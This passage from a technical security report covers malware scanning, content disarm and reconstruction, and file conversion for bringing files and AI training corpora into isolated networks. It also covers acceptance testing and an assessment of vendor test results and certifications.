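Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance each year of holding a working exploit for any given engine, and that the engines are independent. The chance that the attacker can exploit at least one engine is then about 4% with four engines and about 18% with twenty. In OPSWAT's own test, going from four engines to twenty raised detection by about nine percentage points. That improvement is mostly in detecting known malware, which usually needs someone to run it, while the extra engines give skilled attackers more ways to take over the kiosk itself. Operators of an isolated network who worry more about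 skilled attackers could reasonably decide against the extra engines.

If each engine runs in its own sandbox, an attacker who takes over one can make it report "nothing found", but the others still examine the file and can block it. The attacker gains about as much as if that engine had missed the malware. This protection works only if the site blocks or quarantines a file when a single engine flags it. If two engines have to agree, taking over one could be enough to get a file through.

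A hijacked engine can also flag every file. This would hold up deliveries and might tempt staff to turn the engine off, so they should restart it on a clean machine before deciding it is broken.

If each engine runs in its own good sandbox, a site can keep adding unrelated engines as long as they catch more malware and staff can handle the false alarms. Without separate sandboxes, three or four well-chosen engines are probably enough, since Haq and colleagues found diminishing returns from adding more. The money for a fifth would be better spent on isolating the existing ones.

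## Checking billions of training files

A server can scan and rebuild 5,000 documents in about half an hour. The data for training a large AI model can include a million times as many files, and staff can look at only a tiny fraction of them.

### What a corpus looks like on disk

A training corpus is the collection of material a model learns from, and much of it starts as web pages. Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation, regularly copies a large part of the public web and gives the copies away. Paris, Nagel and colleagues (2026), in *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, reported that a two-week crawl collected 2.14 billion pages, which take up 396 terabytes (TB) unpacked, or about 185 kB each. Common Crawl reported 2.16 billion pages for the October crawl.

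Billions of small files are slow to copy and list, so Common Crawl packed the August pages into 100,000 web archive (WARC) files. Each holds about 21,000 pages, compressed to slightly under 1 GB. Another set of files contains only the text of the pages. A separate index in Parquet format has one row per page. According to Hugging Face, its columns include the page's detected file type and the position of its data in the archives. A site can use the index to extract only the PDFs, for example.

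Images, audio and video often come in tar shards, which are archives that bundle files without compressing them. A shard might hold 10,000 photos, each next to a text file with its caption, so a billion photos would fill 100,000 shards. Some image datasets are only a Parquet table of captions and web links. The site then has to download the pictures itself from thousands of servers, and any of them may have changed since someone compiled the table.

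Code and scientific papers add many more small files. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes an open project to train models on code and reports a collection of 654 million files. For *Hidden Secrets in the arXiv*, Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues (2026) gathered the source files of 2.7 million papers from arXiv, a website where researchers post their work. The papers came with 50 million files, including text, figures, PDFs, scripts and a few databases.

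An import path has to check and count the files inside archives, because a log of 100,000 approved WARC files doesn't show that any program examined the 2.14 billion pages in them.

### Which step takes longest

Suppose a site wants to import 5 billion files totaling about one petabyte (PB), or 1,000 TB. The table starts from assumed round numbers.

| Step | Assumption | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Scan with one engine | 20 ms of processor time per file | 28,000 core-hours |
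| Rebuild every file | 500 ms of processor time per file | 694,000 core-hours |
| Review alarms, low rate | 1 in 100,000 files flagged, 5 minutes each | 50,000 files, 4,200 hours |
| Review alarms, high rate | 0.2% of files flagged, 5 minutes each | 10 million files, 833,000 hours |
| Move the data inside | One port at 1 GB per second | 11.6 days |

A cluster with 10,000 processor cores could do all the rebuilding in about three days, and ten ports would move the data in just over a day. Reviewing alarms is much harder to speed up. If each reviewer works 2,000 hours a year, the review would occupy two people for a year at the low rate and more than 400 at the high rate.

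Scanning looks slower at measured rates. OPSWAT's *Standalone DB*, a benchmark of the company's own product, used 5,000 documents, images, web pages, programs and media files on a rented server with 16 virtual processors (vCPUs), each usually about half a physical core.

Five billion files is a million times the number tested. Multiplying the measured time by a million probably overestimates the time for a web corpus, because the test files averaged 1.55 MB and web pages are much smaller. Scaling by total size probably underestimates it, because even a tiny file takes some time to open and record. The actual time is likely to be between these two estimates.

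| Check | Time for 5,000 files | 5 billion web files, scaled by size | 5 billion web files, scaled by number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten engines | 22.6 minutes | 0.7 million vCPU-hours | 6.0 million vCPU-hours |
| Twenty engines | 65 minutes | 2.1 million | 17.3 million |
| CDR | 19.4 minutes | 0.6 million | 5.2 million |
| Ten engines and CDR | 30.4 minutes | 1.0 million | 8.1 million |

The assumed 500 ms for rebuilding falls within the measured range, but 20 ms per engine looks optimistic. With ten engines and CDR, 10,000 vCPUs would take between four and 34 days to process the files. At an assumed four cents per vCPU-hour, the computing would cost roughly $39,000 to $324,000, plus licences. A company that trains large models could afford this. Going from ten to twenty engines nearly tripled the scanning time.

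Published scanning speeds can mislead buyers. OPSWAT also lists a rate of 338,349 "objects" per hour for ten engines, which appears to count every part embedded in a file, or about 127,000 parts for the 5,000 files in this test. A site that mistook objects for files would expect to scan those 5,000 files in less than a minute, and would buy only about 1/25 of the servers it needs.

Sending files one at a time is also wasteful. Trend Micro's *Performance metrics (scan times)* estimates that its cloud scanner takes about four seconds for a text file and three for a JPEG or a video of up to 1.6 GB. Much of that time is presumably overhead unrelated to file size. At four seconds each, 5 billion files would take 5.6 million scanner-hours.

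Reading the data can take longer than the port speed suggests. UK Web Archive (2023) reported that it could process its entire collection of more than 1 PB in about three months. That is roughly 130 MB per second, about an eighth of the assumed port speed, though the three months include processing the pages as well as reading them.

The code project's scan flagged 59,442 of the 654 million files, or about one in 11,000. At that rate, 5 billion files would produce about 455,000 alarms. Reviewing them would take 38,000 hours, or 19 years of work for one person, so review is the bottleneck if a person has to judge every alarm.

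A training site can avoid most of this work by discarding flagged files automatically, because nobody will miss one web page in 11,000, whereas somebody in an office is usually waiting for a blocked file. Staff can review a few hundred flagged files to learn what triggers the engines, and investigate fully if the alarm rate for one source suddenly rises.

### Why code and security text set off alarms

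The code project took this approach and removed every flagged file. It used ClamAV with extra signatures from another provider, except those the provider considered likely to cause false alarms. Even so, many of the alarms look doubtful. Plain text files set off the most, 13,281, ahead of HTML and JavaScript. Two of the ten most frequent signatures were for spam and together matched 2,389 files. Five others appear, from their names, to be general rules for suspicious JavaScript. The project did not report how many of the flagged files were malicious.

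Pennekamp and colleagues searched the source files of the arXiv papers for malware using YARA rules. They examined the hits by hand, and all were false alarms.

Text about computer security is especially likely to cause false alarms. A blog post that explains an attack may quote the malicious script in full, and a file of YARA rules contains the fragments that the rules look for. Discarding these files removes little of the corpus but may remove a lot of its material on computer security. A model trained on the rest could be worse at recognising attacks.

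A site can keep flagged text that it wants for training if it first converts the text to plain characters, because ordinary training never runs the text as code. Some training does run code, for instance to test whether a model's program works, and code for that purpose should take the separate route for programs.

Alarm rates also depend on the source. Pennock, Day and Samaras (2019) reported in *Malware threats in digital preservation* that the British Library's virus checks had flagged 120 of 22,061 old discs, or 0.54%. Most of the flagged files came from discs attached to computer magazines. Three of those discs held harmless joke programs, but another carried a real Windows virus. In the UK Web Archive, flagged material made up less than 0.01% of the stored data. The two rates aren't directly comparable because one is a share of discs and the other a share of data, but a site importing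 old software should probably expect more alarms than one importing web pages.

### Scans by the dataset's host

Some hosts scan files before a site downloads them. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the company scans every file in a repository each time somebody uploads a change. If the scanner flags a file, visitors see a warning, and the company advises the owner to remove it. A file without a result may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. A download program should therefore accept only files with an "ok" result, because a program that rejects only files marked as infected would also accept unscanned ones.

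Cisco scans all public files on Hugging Face, using a version of ClamAV that also looks for malicious code in AI models. VirusTotal (2025) announced that its results for models and datasets would also appear there. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* describes a JFrog scanner designed to reduce false alarms.

These scans are free to the importing site, and it should refuse any file they flag. But if a dataset contains only links to images, the host can't have scanned the images themselves. A clean result for a Parquet table or tar shard is also weak evidence about the images inside unless the scanner unpacked the file. And the owner can upload a new version after the site has looked up the result, so the site should record the hash of the scanned version and check that its download matches.

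AI developers can also scan a corpus selectively. The code project scanned source code, notebooks and discussions of code, but not its documentation, Wikipedia or arXiv text. It also excluded some formats completely, including pickle files and PostScript.

### Why a random sample is not enough

A site could save time by checking a random sample of the files. Sampling works well for estimating how often common problems occur, but it fails against an attacker who needs only one file to get through.

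If a site checks n files chosen at random from a corpus of N, the chance that the sample includes one particular file is n/N. A sample of one million from 5 billion would include a single malicious file 0.02% of the time. To have an even chance of including it, the site would have to check 2.5 billion files, and the engine would still have to detect the attack.

A sample is more likely to include a malicious file when the corpus contains more of them. If n of the N files are sampled and k of the N are malicious, the chance of including at least one malicious file is about 1 − (1 − n/N)^k. With the same sample of one million, this chance reaches 95% only when the corpus has about 15,000 malicious files.

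A clean sample can also be misleading. If 3,000 randomly chosen files contain no malware, the share of malicious files in the whole corpus is probably below 0.1%. In a corpus of 5 billion files, that could still be as many as 5 million.

Samples are useful for estimating how many files a converter damages, or for learning what kinds of text the engines flag. For security, the site has to run quick structural checks on every file. If it can run slower checks on only some files, it should choose them by risk, for example by checking every PDF before any plain text, though an attacker can still exploit any category it skips.

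### Three ways to arrange the import

The table compares three ways to bring a corpus into a training cluster. A canonical format is one simple, strictly defined format into which a site converts incoming content.

| Design | What reaches the training machines | Main weakness | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan and admit | Original files that no engine flagged | An unknown exploit can reach every machine that opens the file | Scanning with many engines, and keeping many parsers patched |
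| Convert outside | New files in a few canonical formats | A hijacked converter can alter the content | Lost detail and failed conversions |
| Convert in a disposable zone inside | New files in a few canonical formats | Hostile originals enter the facility | A second isolated cluster |

#### Scanning everything and admitting the originals

If the isolated network holds the original files, researchers can extract the text again whenever better software appears. But the training machines then need parsers for every format in the corpus, and an attacker who can add files to a public website can try many times to get a zero-day exploit through.

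The scanner also needs access to the actual content. *WebEye* (2018), a system for collecting malicious web traffic, stored web responses as the servers sent them, sometimes compressed, and had to decompress them before ClamAV could examine them reliably. A site that scans web data should likewise decompress any compressed responses before scanning them.

File-size limits can leave large shards unscanned. ClamAV announced the release of a separate tool for scanning archives and disk images that exceed its limit of 2 GB per file. Storage systems with built-in virus scanning may skip large files. NetApp's *Can the file support bypassing virus scan if the maximum file size* explains that its system releases files above a set size, 2 GB by default, without scanning them, even when the administrator has made scanning mandatory. With the default limit, a site could admit every 5 GB shard unscanned.

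Archives sometimes postpone scanning to save work. Pennock and colleagues planned to study whether libraries should scan an item only when a reader asks for it, since readers rarely open most items. Scanning on request would save little work for a training corpus, because the training software reads nearly all of it.

#### Converting outside and verifying at the boundary

This design follows the NCSC's original import pattern. Machines outside the boundary extract the parts the model will learn from, and a small verifier checks every record they send across. The training machines need no PDF reader or video decoder. The site can still run a few engines on the original files, mainly to detect an attack on one of its sources.

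Conversion also reduces the amount of text data to transfer. At 1 GB per second, the compressed August web archives would take 26 hours to transfer, and the compressed text files would take less than two. Other media can grow when converted, because the simplest formats don't use compression. The table shows some examples.

| Material | Canonical format | Size | Time through one port |
|---|---|---|---|
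| Text of one monthly web crawl | Plain characters, assuming three times the compressed size | 19 TB | 5 hours |
| 100,000 hours of speech | 16,000 two-byte samples per second | 12 TB | 3 hours |
| 1 billion images | 512 by 512 raw pixels | 786 TB | 9 days |
| 10,000 hours of video | Raw frames, 1,280 by 720 pixels, 30 per second | 3 PB | 35 days |
| The same video | One raw frame per second | 100 TB | 28 hours |

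Text and speech are easy to import this way, and images are manageable with several ports. Full video is harder to import, so a site has to send either fewer frames or compressed video. Compressed video needs a complex decoder inside the isolated network, which the site should run in a sandbox.

#### Admitting originals to a disposable zone

If a site has confidential originals that it can't process on outside machines, or if its researchers expect to extract the same data many times, it can bring the originals into a separate processing cluster inside the facility. The cluster converts them, sends the results through a verifier to the training machines, and erases its own machines after each batch.

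The processing machines need the same precautions as converters outside the isolated network. The intrusion at Hugging Face showed that an attacker can use credentials from one such machine to reach other clusters. A disposable zone should therefore hold no credentials and connect only to the verifier. Its copy of the originals should be read-only, so that a hijacked machine can't alter later batches.

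For public web data, converting files outside the facility is the better default. It protects the training machines as well as a disposable zone inside the facility would, and it also keeps hostile files out. A disposable zone makes sense when the original files have to be inside anyway.

### A PDF and a photo on their way in

Suppose the August crawl includes a 12-page PDF report on water pumps, and the site converts files outside. The report would go through these steps:

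1. A program looks up PDFs in the crawl's index, finds the report's archive and position, and copies out that record.
2. It checks whether the record is complete. Common Crawl cuts off content at 5 MiB, and before March 2025 the limit was 1 MiB. A PDF normally keeps its table of object positions near the end, so a report that was cut short may not open. The site can download the report again or discard it.
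3. A sandbox without a network connection opens the PDF, extracts the text and discards the rest, including scripts, fonts and attachments. If the pages are scanned images, the sandbox has to use text recognition.
4. The sandbox writes one record with the web address, the date, the number of characters and the text.
5. The record crosses to the verifier, which checks that it has exactly those four fields, that every character is valid, and that the text has the declared length. It rejects control characters and anything over the size limit.
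6. The verifier writes a new record from the values it accepted. The training machines only ever open this record.

An exploit that takes over the sandbox in step 3 can do little more than send a false record. Someone who wants a model to learn false text could also just publish it openly.

A photo of the same pump might arrive as a JPEG of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels. The sandbox decodes it, turns it upright if its metadata specifies a rotation, and shrinks it to 1,024 by 768. It then sends the two dimensions and 2,359,296 bytes of pixel data, three for each pixel. The verifier checks that the byte count matches the dimensions and writes a new PNG. The caption crosses as a text record with the same record number as the photo, so that the training software can match the two.

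The smaller photo has about a fifteenth of the original pixels. A model can still learn from it what a pump looks like, but may not be able to read the label on the casing. A site that trains models to read text in images should keep more pixels and accept the longer transfer.

### What conversion costs in data quality

No public study measures what happens when a site converts billions of mixed files. The arXiv study comes closest, because it tested several cleaning programs on 2.32 million papers. Most researchers write these papers in LaTeX, a system that builds a PDF from text and formatting commands. The programs remove private comments and unused files before publication. Like CDR products, they have to remove parts of a document without breaking it, but they don't try to stop malware.

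Pennekamp and colleagues counted a paper as broken if the program failed, the cleaned paper no longer built, or its pages looked different.

| Program | Papers broken | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| One-line Perl script | 4.2% | 97,000 |
| latexindent.pl | 9.2% | 213,000 |
| ALC-NG, the study's own program | 15% | 348,000 |
| Google's arxiv_latex_cleaner | 19% | 441,000 |
| arXiv Cleaner | 80% | 1.9 million |
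| Submission Sanitizer & Flattener | 85% | 2 million |

The Perl script broke the fewest papers partly because it removes only simple comments. Google's program removes more, but it relies on text patterns that can also match ordinary content. In LaTeX, a percent sign usually starts a comment, but inside a sample of computer code it may be part of the code. If a program deletes everything after that sign, it damages the sample while the rest of the paper looks fine. This error is worse for training than an outright failure because no one at the site will notice it.

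These figures probably overstate the harm to a text corpus. The comparison was exact to the pixel, so a paper counted as broken if a line moved slightly, even if every word survived. But the programs started from LaTeX source, which labels headings and equations. A PDF often has only characters at positions on a page, so a converter has to infer the order of columns and table cells.

In the same study, the parser that looked for comments met errors in 681,000 papers, about a quarter of the collection. The team ignored the errors and skipped an average of about 10 kB of content in each affected paper. A converter that refused any file with an error would have rejected all of these papers. A separate 15% of the papers did not build with current software, even before cleaning.

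The team stopped any parsing or building after five minutes and killed the LaTeX program if its log exceeded 2 GB. By comparison, these limits ended only 388 analyses early.

The code project also lost far more data to conversion than to malware scanning. It excluded 3 million of its initial 11 million notebooks (files that mix code, text and results) because of parsing errors. That 27% loss is about 3,000 times the share of files that the malware scan removed.

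A site could reduce these losses by letting the converter outside the boundary accept imperfect files, while the verifier strictly checks its output. The converter could then skip a damaged figure or guess at a missing bracket. This is safer than making the verifier lenient, though it lets more garbled text into the corpus.

Conversion fails more often on old files, unusual scripts and pages with many tables or equations, so a corpus could lose most of its older engineering papers while the overall failure rate looks acceptable. By contrast, losing a quarter of a web corpus at random may do little harm, because the web has plenty more text. The site should count failures separately for each source, language and format, and compare a few hundred converted files from each group with the originals. If it keeps the originals outside the isolated network, it can convert the failed ones again when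 better software is available.

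## Testing whether the checks work

A kiosk with a broken scanner can look the same as one that has found nothing. An acceptance test can reveal the fault by sending files with known problems through the import path and comparing the results with the expected ones. A site should run the test before it relies on the path, and again after every update to an engine, the rebuilder, the operating system or the settings.

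### What to put in the test set

The standard test file is EICAR, a harmless line of 68 characters that antivirus makers have agreed to flag as malware. It normally has the extension ".com", so a file-type allowlist would block it before any antivirus engine scanned it. Because it is plain text, staff can save it as "notes.txt" so that it reaches the engines.

| Test item | Expected result | What a wrong result reveals |
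|---|---|---|
| EICAR in a hidden folder, and again on a second partition | Every signature-based engine flags both copies | An engine is off, or the kiosk doesn't read the whole drive |
| EICAR in an archive, behind enough filler to exceed the scanner's data limit | Refused | The scanner skips the rest and reports the archive as clean |
| Two archives for each unpacking limit, one just under it and one just over | First admitted, second refused | The limit is off, or its real value differs from the one staff chose |
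| Ten archives inside one, each under the output limit but together over it | Refused | The count restarts for each inner archive |
| A harmless Windows program renamed "survey.png" | Refused | The path trusts file extensions |
| A photo with a ZIP archive appended (a polyglot) | Refused, or rebuilt without the archive | The path checks only the start of a file |
| An archive in which one file has a password | That file refused | "Nothing found" counts as approval |
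| A PDF cut off halfway, and a ZIP archive with a wrong checksum | Both refused, and the next file goes through normally | A failed scan counts as clean, or one bad file stops the queue |
| A Word macro and a PDF script that each show a message | Copies arrive without them | The rebuilder is off or misses that kind of content |
| A USB device that poses as a keyboard and types one word | No word appears | The kiosk accepts devices other than storage |
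| 3,000 ordinary files | Nearly all arrive undamaged | The checks are too strict, or rebuilding breaks files |

Staff need to see each engine's own result for the EICAR test file. One alarm blocks the file, so the final verdict looks right even if three of four engines are switched off. An engine that relies only on a learned classifier may ignore EICAR, in which case the site should ask its vendor for another harmless test file.

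The archives just under the limits matter as much as those just over, because a path that refused every file would pass most of the other tests. If the output limit is 30 GB, one archive could unpack to 29 GB and another to 31 GB. It is hard to build a file that reliably takes a certain time to scan, so staff can test the time limit by setting it to one second on a spare kiosk and sending that kiosk an ordinary large archive. They should also kill one engine mid-scan and check that the path holds the file.

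Staff should unpack the rebuilt Word file and look for the macro itself. If they only open the file and see no message, the macro may still be there but blocked by Word. They should also try to open the delivered photo with an archive program.

### Refusals and damage among ordinary files

The ordinary files should come from past deliveries, in roughly the usual mix of formats. If the path refuses 12 of 3,000 files, or 0.4%, the true rate is probably between 0.2% and 0.7%. A site that imports 100,000 files a month should then expect between 200 and 700 wrongful refusals a month, and can decide whether it has the staff to deal with them.

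Software can check for damage by comparing page counts, text, spreadsheet values and image sizes before and after rebuilding. People should also look through a few hundred of the rebuilt copies. But a file can look right and still not work. *Sanitized Source* (2026), a study published by the training organisation SANS, covers project files for the small computers that control industrial machines. Changes to these files can alter what a machine does, so the study describes a method for confirming that a project still operates reliably after CDR. A site that imports such files should load the rebuilt copies into a spare controller before anyone uses them.

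### What a clean result proves

If the path misses a share p of a certain kind of malicious file, a site that tests n independently chosen files of that kind has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of seeing no misses. With p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is about 5%, so a site that sees no misses in 3,000 tests can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 0.1%. For other numbers of tests without a miss, the 95% upper bound is roughly 3/n. A single miss in 3,000 tests would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

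The test files have to be substantially different from each other. If someone makes 3,000 files by putting each of 30 macros into 100 documents, the result for one document largely predicts the results for the other 99 with the same macro. The test is then closer to a test of 30 files than of 3,000, and the bound is about 10%.

The calculation also assumes that future files will resemble the test files, but an attacker's files will not. A test set can contain only techniques that its makers know. An attacker can also buy the same product, try many variants against it and send only one that passes. If each variant has a 0.1% chance of passing, 5,000 attempts give a 99% chance of finding at least one. The bound helps estimate how much common malware will get through, but it is almost no help in estimating whether a targeted attack will succeed.

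Tests of fixed rules do not need such statistics. If the path rejects a 31 GB archive, the output limit works for that type of archive, and sending the same file another 2,999 times would provide no more information.

### The test behind OPSWAT's 100% score

OPSWAT advertises "100% Protection" for the CDR software in its kiosks, citing a test by the British company SE Labs. The published report, SE Labs' *Content Disarm and Reconstruction (CDR)* (2023), covers only OPSWAT's product. Under SE Labs' rules for single-product reports, set out in *Public and private testing*, OPSWAT paid for the test and could have kept a bad score private.

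The testers hid attacks in common formats such as office documents, web pages and archives. OPSWAT (2024) also lists images and Windows shortcuts, and says the malware would have given the testers remote access to a victim's computer once the file was opened. The product scored 100% both for eliminating threats and for preserving the useful parts of files. Neither SE Labs' summary nor OPSWAT's announcement mentions attacks on the CDR software itself or gives the number of files tested. A buyer should look up that number in the full report, because 100% of 30 files is much weaker evidence than 100% of 3,000.

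SE Labs refuses to publish comparisons of several products if one of the vendors has paid, partly because readers might wonder how many unpublished tests came before the "right" result. That doubt applies to single-product reports too. If five vendors each have a product that misses 1% of malicious files, and each pays for a test with 100 files, there is about a 90% chance that at least one will have a perfect score to announce. Nothing suggests that OPSWAT withheld a worse result, but outsiders see only the reports that vendors choose to publish.

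OPSWAT has since had perfect scores from two other laboratories. SecureIQLab's *2024 Content Disarm and Reconstruction (CDR) Validation Report* (2024) gives it 100% in all 12 file categories, including polyglots and decompression bombs, but doesn't give the number of files in any category. It points out that only a site's policy determines whether CDR has failed. If the policy is to remove macros, a spreadsheet that stops calculating counts as a success. This is reasonable, but it means a site with different settings can't assume the same result. The report also gives decompression bombs 100% for usability after cleaning, without explaining what usability means for a decompression bomb.

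OPSWAT (2026) announced the other score in September, from an AV-Comparatives test with more than 300 cases in about 50 formats. If the cases were a random sample, 300 without a miss would put the miss rate below about 1%. But the test had only about six cases per format, and six without a miss can't rule out a miss rate of 39% for any one format. OPSWAT's *Prevention-First File Security* credits AV-Comparatives with designing the method independently but doesn't mention who paid for the test. According to AV-Comparatives' *Funding*, its commissioned tests carry the name of whoever commissioned them, so a buyer can check the report for a name.

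These results make it unlikely that the product fails often on ordinary malicious documents. They are weaker evidence about a particular kiosk, which may have different settings and a newer version of the software.

### What the Common Criteria certificate covers

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating security products. The vendor writes a security target, which lists the product's security functions and the conditions it assumes. A laboratory evaluates the product against that document, and a national body issues the certificate. In February 2026 Italy's cybersecurity agency, the Agenzia per la Cybersicurezza Nazionale (2026), certified two OPSWAT products from 2025: MetaDefender Kiosk 4.7.6, which reads the drives, and MetaDefender Core 5.14.2, which analyses the files.

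The certificate lists no protection profile (a shared set of requirements for one type of product). OPSWAT instead defined its own requirements in *Security Target MetaDefender Core & MetaDefender Kiosk* (2025).

| Area | Evaluated | Not evaluated |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Passing files to local antivirus engines and collecting the results | The engines themselves, custom scanners, YARA rule sources and cloud scanning |
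| CDR | Removing listed kinds of content from listed file types | Unlocking password-protected files |
| Other file checks | Finding programs with known flaws, and detecting sensitive data | – |
| Users | Passwords, roles and logs | Single sign-on, Active Directory (Microsoft's user directory), visitor management and password recovery by email |
| Connections | Encrypted links between Kiosk, Core and remote administrators | Use with OPSWAT's Vault server, and sending files to its cloud service |
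| Updates | Digital signatures | – |
| Platform | – | Windows and the kiosk hardware |

None of the requirements sets a minimum detection rate. The product could meet the scanning requirement with engines that detect little malware, as long as it passed files to them and reported their results.

The security target also assumes that users are trusted and that nobody can reach the equipment without permission. Its list of threats includes malware in files on portable media, but not a hostile device such as a BadUSB stick. ANSSI's kiosk specification assumes nearly the opposite. A site that expects visitors to bring their own drives should therefore test the ports itself, even if the software is certified.

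The certificate is at level EAL4+, and the "+" includes penetration testing by an evaluator who assumes a highly capable attacker. OPSWAT's *Product Compliance & Certifications* describes evaluations of this kind as focusing on internal processes and design documentation, which understates what this one covers. The certificate is good evidence that an outsider would struggle to log in as an administrator or install a forged update, provided the site meets the stated conditions.

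sec-certs' *MetaDefender Core v5.14.2 & MetaDefender Kiosk v4.7.6*, a page in a database of certificates, lists it as valid until February 2031. The software will change long before then. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria Certification Report* (2021), on earlier versions of the same products, warns that a certificate applies only to the identified version in its evaluated configuration. The 2025 target lists ClamAV 1.4.1 among the engines, which lacks the June 2025 fix to its PDF parser. A site should install updates anyway, accept that the certificate no longer describes exactly what it runs, and repeat its own acceptance test.

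The security target can help with that test because it lists the content that CDR should remove from each format. The list includes scripts, attachments, form fields and embedded fonts in PDFs, cells in CSV tables that a spreadsheet program would run as formulas, and PowerPoint links triggered by moving the mouse over them. A site can make one harmless test file for each entry that its settings are supposed to remove. The list has no entry for JSON, Parquet or safetensors, so a training cluster needs other evidence for most of its imports.

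### Measures to watch in operation

An acceptance test can miss problems that develop slowly or appear only in real deliveries. Four measures help to find them.

**Files not fully checked.** When a check cannot finish, the site should count the files it refuses separately from those it admits anyway. The number admitted should be zero. Breaking down the refusals by engine and format helps locate faults. If one engine's timeouts rise from 0.1% to 3% of files the day after an update, the update is probably the cause. A sudden fall to zero is also suspicious, because the software may have started counting timeouts as clean results.

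The record of each override should show who approved it, for which file, and why. If 40 of the 50 overrides in a quarter involve one supplier's drawing format, the site should find a safe way to convert that format. Otherwise, staff get used to approving overrides without looking closely.

**Age of signatures and patches.** The site should measure the age of a signature set from the day the vendor issued it, and track the oldest set on any engine, because an average can hide an engine that stopped updating months ago. With the Monday courier described earlier, signatures should never be more than ten days old, so an age of 11 days means that a delivery or an installation failed. The site should measure patch delays separately, from the release of a fix to its installation.

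**Time from request to delivery** includes waiting for approval and for someone to review alarms, which can take much longer than the scan. Suppose 95 of 100 requests take an hour and the other five take six days. The average is about eight hours, which hides both the usual fast service and the few long waits. The site should track the median and the slowest 5% instead. People who wait six days for a file are the most likely to carry it in on their own USB stick.

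Files that bypass the import path don't appear in any of these numbers, so the site has to look for them inside the network. The import log should hold the hash of every delivered file. Once a quarter, staff can pick 200 supplier manuals and datasets from machines inside the network and look up their hashes in the log. If a file has no match and nobody has edited it since delivery, it probably came in some other way, and the person who brought it in may be able to say which check was too slow.
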